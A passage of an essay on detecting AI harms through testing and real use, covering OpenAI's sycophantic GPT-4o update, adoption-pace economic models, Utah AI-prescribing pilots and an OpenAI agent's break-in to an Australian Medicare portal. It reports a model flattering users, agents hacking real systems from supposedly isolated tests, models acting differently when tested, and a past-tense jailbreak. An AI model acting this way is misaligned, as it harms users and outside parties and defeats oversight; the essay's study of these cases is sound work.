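Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The headcounts are also rough. Bengio and colleagues give a more cautious figure of at least 700 million weekly users for the leading AI systems, and using it would lower each count by an eighth.

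These figures show how many vulnerable people depend on the model responding well, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any large population are in crisis, and many of these users would have been in distress without a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it.

A small trial would reveal very little about how a model handles users with signs of psychosis or mania. Among 3,000 weekly users, about two would show such signs. Suppose, for illustration, that the model mishandled a tenth of these cases. It would then fail about 1 user in 14,000, and a trial of 3,000 people would have an 81% chance of including none of the users it failed. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 56,000 people in a week.

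Even after release, messages that show signs of psychosis or mania are hard to count because they are rare. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1 message in 10,000 shows these signs, a million messages include 100 that do. A detector that found all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI therefore warns that small changes in its method can greatly change its estimates.

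A developer can seek out rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. OpenAI and a group of clinicians chose conversations that models were likely to fail on and built tests from them. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders judged that an updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These tests are good for comparing two models, but they do not measure how often either fails in ordinary use. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who judged the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

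OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. It had to learn how large the problem was from people's use of its models, but it can now test each new model for part of the problem before release.

### Harms that build up slowly

Adding more people to a trial does little to help it detect harms that take years to appear. If a million people smoked for a month, researchers who followed them for that month could find no lung cancer caused by smoking. To detect a slow harm, a trial has to last about as long as the harm takes to appear, or measure an early sign that reliably predicts it. High blood pressure is such a sign for strokes, but doctors know this only because earlier researchers followed many people for years.

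Most of the slow harms people fear from AI have no equally well-established sign. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They add that it is hard to tell whether a change in someone's behaviour is a brief adjustment to a new tool or a lasting loss. This uncertainty matters most for children, whose skills and habits are still forming. An eight-year-old who uses AI for homework may not show the full effect until eighteen.

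A ten-year trial also could not certify a particular chatbot, because the product would no longer be on sale when the results arrived. OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Researchers could still study habits that stay the same across versions, such as letting AI write every first draft.

Companies tend to measure what they can see quickly, such as whether users like an answer. OpenAI did this in April 2025, and the results misled the company.

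### A flattering model that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tried them separately, but it thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

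Before release, the combined model did well on automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to check their suspicion. It decided to trust the users and launch the model.

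The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The model's flattery was mostly a risk that OpenAI could have tested for before release but didn't. It was common enough for a few experts to sense it, and a few hundred questions about bad plans and wrong opinions would probably have exposed it. A larger user trial of the same kind would have made matters worse, because people often enjoy flattery, and the company would have had even stronger evidence that they liked the new model.

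Some effects of sycophancy also take time to appear. OpenAI initially said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy hearing that her plan to quit her job is brilliant, then regret quitting two months later. OpenAI could have run a better trial by asking users again after they had acted on the advice, or by having independent people judge whether the advice was good.

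OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good, and sometimes to offer a new version to volunteers first. OpenAI could repair the damage within days because the model ran on its own computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A similar mistake in such a model would be much harder to undo.

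### Many users at once

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. A navigation app may save one driver ten minutes by sending her down a quiet side street, but if it sends everybody there, the street jams. A trial that gives the app to a few hundred scattered drivers would show only the benefit. Comparing individual users with non-users does not work well either, because the non-users are stuck in the same traffic. To catch such harms, researchers need to test the technology on a whole connected group, such as a town, a school or a market, and compare it with similar groups that lack the technology. A simulation may also help if its designers know how people affect one another.

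Researchers in theoretical computer science recently experienced a harm of this kind. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. Its program committee, which chooses the papers, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

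The AI may have helped each author, and many of the papers may be good, but the people who have to read them lose time. The committee has 99 members. For every paper to be read by three members, each member would have to read about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Outside reviewers can read some of them, but other conferences need those reviewers too. An AI company that tested its model on theoretical computer science would see only that it writes better proofs, not that it adds to reviewers' work.

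The committee did get a warning from conferences with earlier deadlines. Submissions to SODA, another theory conference, had risen by 50%, and those to ITCS by 66%. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 papers, up from 20,000 a year before. The warning gave STOC time to write new rules before its deadline of 2 November 2026. According to STOC's call for papers, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, authors must give their names and post their papers publicly, and each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers may use AI to help them if the authors agree.

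Submissions still went slightly above the top of the expected range. We cannot tell from this whether the rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. The committee calls the rules experiments. The earlier conferences were, in effect, an unplanned test for the later ones.

Users who rely on the same system can also affect one another without knowing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of AI models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them at once. Models from different developers may share weaknesses too, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

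Rare failures have different effects when many companies share the same software. Suppose a thousand companies each use their own software, and each program fails on one day in a thousand. On an average day, one company has a failure and the rest can help its customers. If all thousand use the same program, there are no failures on most days, but about once every three years it fails at all of them at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the result of a trial at a single company, because such a trial can't show whether failures at different companies are independent, as the rule of three assumes.

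### When people respond

People may also adapt to a technology in ways that make it more dangerous. A driver with a partly automated car may watch the road closely in the first week but be reading her messages by the third month. Bengio and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A short trial would miss this bias if participants had not yet learned to trust the system, or if they paid more attention because researchers were watching. A test for this kind of harm has to give ordinary people enough time and freedom to form new habits.

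The uses of a technology can change too. OpenAI says that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery that is annoying when a model helps draft emails can be dangerous when people ask it whether to stop taking their medication. The company could have tested the model's responses thoroughly and still misjudged the harm if it was wrong about what people were asking.

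Attackers adapt fastest, since they are trying to defeat the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A fixed list of forbidden requests can therefore go out of date as soon as attackers see what the model refuses. Developers partly address this through red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and change their approach as they go. But the risk may still be high if a red team finds nothing, because it may have had too little time or access. Models may adapt too, since some behave differently when they detect a test.

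STOC's committee also faced human adaptation. Authors responded to better AI by submitting more papers, and the committee responded with new rules. Authors may now adapt to the rules, for instance by using AI to write the script for the video. Testing the rules on last year's authors would not have shown how this year's authors would respond.

### Tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. Some of the gap comes from poor tests. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would not help with a real problem.

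Better test questions would not close the whole gap between how models perform on tests and how they behave in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

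Models can also have less computing power in tests than in real use. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, lists "evaluations run at a fraction of real deployment compute" among the field's weaknesses. Models can often do more with more computing power to work through a problem, so a developer that tests a model with little of it may underestimate what a determined customer could get the model to do.

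Real use provides the missing evidence, but often late, which is why governments face the evidence dilemma. Developers can get some of that evidence earlier by making tests more realistic, for example by letting a model work for days with the tools and freedom a customer would give it.

Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have broken into real companies from internal environments that OpenAI and Anthropic had believed were secure. Anthropic disclosed that in its cases it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The companies the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in a test, and it made little difference to them that the models were unreleased. A developer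 therefore has to check that a test is properly isolated before running it, especially if the test is meant to show how dangerous the model is.

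## Should adoption be slower or faster when harm shows only in use?

When only real use can reveal a harm, a society could hold the technology back to limit the damage, or spread it sooner to find out whether it is harmful. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different recommendations, mainly because they assume different ways of learning about harm.

### If time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. People may later discover that the new technology has very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Sectors using the technology would then want to switch back, but some could not. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

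Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and suppose that if so, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, so μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the equation, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. These figures don't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as fast if none do.

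A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Let y₀ and y₁ be the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and g₀ and g₁ the rates at which they improve. Let r be the yearly rate at which society discounts the future, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and D the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of y₁. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

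y₁ − y₀ > μλη × [y₀/(r − g₀) + (D − 1)y₁/(r − g₁)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the sector's permanent loss if that happens, in today's terms. The sector would lose the old technology's output and suffer damage greater than the new technology's output.

Adoption should therefore be gradual. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and others should follow as μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. In the main example, if every sector switched at once and a disaster came, half of them would be stuck with the new technology. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later, because society should be fairly sure that no disaster is coming before it risks the most dangerous sectors.

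A technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman compare new technologies that improve by 2.6% and 3.8% a year with an old one that improves by 2%. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one. This is partly because misuse of a more capable technology does more damage, and partly because of the discount rate. At 4% a year, the rate barely exceeds the faster technology's growth, so losses that grow with the technology count for nearly as much in the distant future as they do now. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows this way has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, for the slower technology and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, for the faster one. The benefits stretch just as far into the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

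This result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 6%, with everything else the same, the rule gives full adoption after about 31 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one. Gradual adoption is still justified at that rate, but delaying a better technology longer is not.

Private firms would adopt earlier than they should under the rule, because they suffer only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or letting the safer sectors use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait.

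### If only use reveals it

If a harm appears only in use, a society learns nothing about it by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's lab learning with learning by doing. His model has two periods. In the first, a society adopts AI at a level x between 0 (no use) and 1 (full use). Full use brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the society notices by the end of the first period with probability x, so wider use makes detection more likely. It then chooses how much to use AI in the second period, whose payoffs it discounts by a factor δ.

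Suppose first that adoption is reversible. A society that notices harm stops using AI, and one that has seen none adopts it fully. The expected payoff is

x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + μx(d − b)].

The term μx(d − b), the value of learning, is the chance of discovering a real harm multiplied by the net loss the society then avoids.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the chance of harm is 25% and the discount factor is 0.9. Then b − μd is zero, so AI would be worth nothing on average to a society that could not learn. For a society that can learn, the payoff reduces to 0.675x, where x is the level of adoption, so it is highest with full adoption.

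If adoption is irreversible, whatever the society adopted in the first period keeps doing harm after the discovery. The society can avoid harm only from the remaining 1 − x, so the payoff becomes 0.675x(1 − x). This is highest when x is one half, because the society would learn too little from a smaller first step and have too little left to protect after a larger one.

Now suppose that a laboratory would discover a real harm half the time, without any public use. The society then learns nothing extra by adopting early. If early adoption is also irreversible, the payoff is 0.3375(1 − x), and the society should wait.

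| How the society learns | Can it undo adoption? | Best first-period adoption | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | Full | 0.675 |
| Use | No | Half | 0.169 |
| Laboratory that finds half of harms | Yes | Any level | 0.338 |
| Laboratory that finds half of harms | No | None | 0.338 |

Even a mediocre laboratory is valuable when adoption is irreversible. In this example, a laboratory that detected a real harm only a quarter of the time would do as well as the best irreversible trial, because nobody would be stuck with a harm it detected.

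The best first step also depends on how likely the society initially thinks harm is. If adoption is irreversible, a society that puts the chance of harm at 20% should adopt fully if it cannot learn, but start at about 69% adoption if it can. At 28%, it should not adopt at all if it cannot learn, but should start at about 42% if it can. Above roughly 28.5%, it should not adopt even to learn. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

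A formula in the January 2024 draft puts this last limit at about 61%, but it does not follow from the draft's payoffs. Under those payoffs, for instance, full adoption loses 0.55 on average when the chance of harm is 50%. The draft's formula for the irreversible case gives a best first step of 57% in the main example, but the payoff is highest at exactly 50%. These errors do not undermine the general argument, which Gans (2025) repeats in the version published in *Economic Policy*.

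Gans also considers preparation that limits the harm. If it cut the damage in the reversible example from 4 to 3, the total payoff would rise from 0.675 to 0.925, but the part that comes from learning would fall to 0.45. A society that copes well with harm therefore has less reason to adopt quickly to learn about the harm.

### Choosing between the models

The two models differ in the kind of harm they consider more than in their economics. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, or might increase the risk. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. He trusts them less when people change their behaviour in response, as pupils do when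 AI can write their essays. A weakness in an encryption method fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and the flood of papers at STOC fits Gans's.

The case for a pause depends on people learning about the harms during it. This is Gans's main point about pausing, as summarised in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, and it is hard to dispute. As an alternative to both a pause and full adoption, his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments that could expose harms while it is still possible to limit them.

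Some harms appear only with both wide use and time, such as a rare side effect that takes years to develop. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build a model in which people learn about harm both from use and from the passage of time, and nobody can reverse adoption. They recommend a cap on how fast use may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

A company under such a cap may know more about the danger than the regulator does. It may also be more eager to expand than society would like, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. If even this company chooses to grow more slowly than the cap allows, its caution probably benefits society too. The regulator therefore does not need to know everything the company knows. The cap gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn, but Koh and Sanguanmoo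 leave open where to set it, who should decide, and how to enforce it.

### Required trials

The more a small trial can reveal, the smaller the best first step is. In Gans's model, doubling the number of users doubles the chance of noticing harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume diminishing returns instead. For example, if the chance that a trial reveals something grew with the square root of the share of people in it, a trial on 1% of the population would have a 10% chance of revealing something. Putting that into Gans's irreversible example lowers the best first step from a half to a third of the population and raises the payoff from 0.169 to 0.26.

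Guerreiro and colleagues also ask how to get a company to run such a trial. A developer may honestly believe that its product is safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose a product would earn $10 million, the law makes its developer pay for any damage, and the regulator sees a 20% chance of $100 million in damage. A developer who agreed would expect to pay $20 million and wouldn't release the product, but one who put the chance at 5% would expect to pay $5 million and would release it. The threat of having to pay is weaker still if the damage could bankrupt the company, because it can't pay more than it owns.

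Taxing developers in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would avoid some of this. But to get the right amount of testing, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the number of users directly. The regulator allows full release at once if its initial estimate of the harm is low enough. Otherwise it limits the product to a trial group, then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Financial regulators already do something similar with "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them.

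In this model, the two-stage policy is best according to the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that was too fearful would keep good products off the market, and nothing in the model would correct it. The recommendation also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the product after the trial. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so the regulator either allows or forbids the product at the start. Gans's irreversible case is more useful here, because a trial that leaves a few people stuck with a harm can still protect everyone else.

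Users will not always make up for this lack of caution. They may choose an AI tool because it saves effort today and overlook its effect on their memory or concentration. If so, the developer can charge them as if the tool did them no harm, and has even less reason to test it.

### The AI companies' case for gradual deployment

AI companies defend gradual deployment with an argument much like Gans's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that some long-term risks are hard to imagine precisely, and that the only appropriate way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn". OpenAI has also argued that releasing steadily stronger systems gives people and governments time to adjust, which a single large jump would not.

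A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute took the opposite view. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident the risks would be manageable, and called for a pause of at least six months in training anything stronger than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is evidence in the companies' favour, but a serious risk need not lead to disaster within three years.

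Another criticism, based on the economic models, is that companies choose their own pace. A developer receives the revenue from an early release, while other people suffer most of any harm. Even a well-meaning developer may be too optimistic. Some companies do hold products back voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before releasing the model more widely. Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented their paper, people often dismissed the idea that a company would do this. But a company can abandon a voluntary limit when a competitor gets ahead.

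Releasing models in steps also helps only if the steps are far enough apart for the company to learn from one before taking the next. If evidence about a model takes six months to arrive and the company releases a stronger one every three months, each release decision relies on evidence about a model at least two versions old.

Not every early release teaches something useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies businesses deciding when to adopt AI, and finds that the value of early use depends on whether the knowledge will carry over to later systems. Staff who spend a year working around one model's quirks may have to start again when the company replaces it. A small pilot that teaches a business how to test any model may be more useful than using one model across the company. Similarly, a society could have hundreds of millions of people using a model and learn little if nobody collects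 the right information.

Altman's argument and Gans's model also assume that society can act on what it learns, which it could not do after a harm that left it unable to learn.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is releasing a prescribing AI in fixed stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to write first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how a doctor's role changes as the number of patients grows.

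| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample of prescriptions each week |

The state has also limited what can go wrong. The AI can treat only adults, does not handle severe acne, and must choose from treatments approved in advance. It can prescribe creams and gels but no pills. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state decides otherwise.

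This is close to Gans's reversible case, since a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it. Approving each prescription in advance also lets the state learn about the AI's mistakes before they reach patients. In the second stage, a patient could use the wrong treatment for a day before a doctor saw the mistake, and in the third, a doctor might never see it.

The patient numbers are small for detecting rare harms. By the rule of three, if the first stage showed no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. After 500 harmless cases, it could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but a disagreement does not always mean harm, and a doctor who sees only what the AI saw may make the same mistake. Moving to the next stage after a set number of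 patients is also safe only if too many errors would prevent it.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and then roughly 10% at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, there would be about ten mistakes in 10,000 renewals, and a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all of them. Random sampling measures common errors well, but finding rare ones depends on patients and pharmacists reporting them.

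People also disagreed about whether that pilot was safe enough to begin. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In a separate statement, the department says its 12-month pilots are meant to collect evidence before the state makes policy, and that taking part does not mean the state endorses a product. The legal position is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla Health's AI needed approval as a medical device.

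Other states can watch Utah's results without exposing their own patients. Gans notes that if every government would rather learn from somebody else's trial, too few will run one.

### How soon does anyone notice?

Gans's model assumes that after full adoption, a society will always discover any harm before it has to decide again. This assumption matters more when the society is pessimistic. Suppose the chance of harm in the reversible example is 30% instead of 25%. Full adoption then has an expected payoff of 0.43 if the society always notices harm in time, but only 0.025 if it notices half the time. If the chance of noticing falls below about 47%, the society should not adopt AI at all.

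Some harms become obvious quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, because users could see the problem in their own conversations. But in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out for nearly three months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembles a timeline of the incident from press reports and OpenAI's account.

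| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Somebody at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's signals intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

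*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The direct harm therefore seems to have been small, but the delay would have been the same if the agent had taken something more valuable.

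OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the break-in, and did so only because a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had led it to review what its models had done during training and testing. It then took roughly four more weeks to tell Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Australian government was also slow, as the agency first asked for details 12 days after OpenAI's email.

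OpenAI was running this research model itself, so the case does not directly test what happens after public release. Harm should have been easier to notice here than after a release, because a developer can inspect the records of its own tests. It has much less chance of seeing what thousands of customers do with an agent, and no chance of seeing what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

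The delay was also long compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace by METR's measurements, it grows by about 60% in 84 days. By the time Australia heard about the break-in, companies could have been testing or selling considerably more capable agents. A rule requiring companies to report within a few days would have removed most of the four weeks OpenAI spent investigating, but not the eight weeks before it knew it had something to report.

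## Have readiness scores and rehearsals predicted how societies coped?

Australia learned how fast it could respond to a break-in by an AI agent only when one happened. Governments try to learn such things earlier by scoring countries on their preparations or by rehearsing an emergency. Both methods produce forecasts, since a high score implies that a country will cope better than others, and a part of a plan that fails in rehearsal is expected to fail in a real emergency. COVID-19, Hurricane Katrina and the European debt crisis later tested some of these forecasts.

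### The two best-prepared countries

Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories. Five cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients and keeping international commitments. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as government effectiveness, inequality and public trust.

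The Global Health Security Index's makers prepared it carefully. According to their launch announcement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, they ran a pilot and consulted 21 experts from 13 countries. Then 110 researchers from the Economist Intelligence Unit spent a year collecting data, which governments could check. The researchers used public information, so they could record that a country had a plan, but not whether anyone would follow it.

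The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, with 83.5 points, and Britain ranked second. Patel and Sridhar (2021), in *Toward better pandemic preparedness*, point out that two years later the United States had the world's highest Covid-19 death toll, at more than 700,000. Britain's toll was seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had suggested in March 2020 would be a "good outcome".

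In *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020), the makers of the index replied that their main finding had been that no country was fully prepared, so ranking first did not mean being ready. That is a reasonable defence of the scores, but a ranking still implies that the top countries should do better than the rest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative accepts that the index did not anticipate a poor response by high-scoring countries such as the United States, and notes that South Korea and Thailand made far better use of similar capacities.

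Two bad results are too few to discredit a ranking of 195 countries, and the American total is high partly because the country's population is very large. Testing the ranking properly requires comparing all the scores with all the outcomes, and researchers have disagreed for years about how to do that.

### Scores against deaths

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It examined separately how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, because a country can do well on one and badly on the other. It then adjusted both figures for factors a health ministry could not quickly change. These included season, altitude and national income for infections, and age for deaths. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people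 who died.

They then added 12 measures of preparedness, including the index and the World Health Organization's own evaluations. None had a meaningful association with either outcome, but greater trust was meaningfully associated with fewer infections. The model implies about 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40% fewer if people everywhere trusted one another as much as Danes do.

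Bollyky and colleagues say those percentages would follow if the link were causal, but their method can't show that it is. Low trust between people also tends to go with corruption and income inequality, so a government campaign to raise trust might not bring the same benefit. The seasonal, geographical and economic factors they adjusted for left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

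The main reply, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), argued that crude comparisons are unfair to well-prepared countries because these countries count their dead more completely and have older populations.

Differences in age alone can make one country look much worse than another. Suppose a virus kills 1 in 1,000 people under 65 and 20 in 1,000 people over 65. A country with 5% of its people over 65 would lose about 2 people per 1,000, and a country with 20% over 65 would lose almost 5. The older country's death rate would be more than twice as high, even though people of the same age faced the same risk in both.

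Ledesma and colleagues accounted for undercounting by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They accounted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if its people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice that number, and the world average was 1.79.

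Adjusting for age reversed the result across 183 countries. Before the adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, so better-prepared countries tended to do marginally worse. After it, the correlation was −0.39. After accounting for income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio. The journal corrected the paper four months later, in November 2023.

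### Which analysis is stronger?

The *Lancet* study is the stronger of the two. It had already allowed for uncounted deaths and age, and it adjusted for many more differences between countries. It also used the scores published before the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 scores, which were based on a framework that the GHS Index team had revised with COVID-19 in mind. They found nearly identical results with the 2019 scores.

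More seriously, the link that Ledesma and colleagues found disappeared when they replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They say this is because those estimates rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, and so miss more of the deaths in badly prepared countries. This is plausible, since Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that prepared countries kept fuller records. But it means the evidence for the index depends on one model of unrecorded deaths. The *Lancet* study used estimates from the same institute, so it could share some of the same errors.

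The authors also had a stake in the answer, since Nuclear Threat Initiative's *GHS Index* (2019) names Jennifer Nuzzo, the study's senior author, as one of the index's two leaders. The study still deserves consideration, but its result would be more convincing if researchers without that stake also found it.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe a 2025 study of theirs from New Zealand that gives the index better support. They used pre-pandemic scores, adjusted for income and corruption, and separated islands from other countries. Among non-islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths. For a country that would otherwise have lost 100 people per 100,000, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000.

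The score did not predict excess deaths among islands, which averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Many islands had closed their borders, which protected them, but the index gave countries credit for not having restricted trade and travel in earlier outbreaks, as international health rules advise.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly figures from 2015 to 2024, so that they didn't have to guess at unrecorded deaths. Higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. This suggests that much of the index's apparent success comes from telling rich countries from poorer ones, which can be done without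 an index. There could still be a real link within each group, because splitting 59 countries in two makes one harder to detect.

The index's apparent link to deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores then went with fewer deaths per person.

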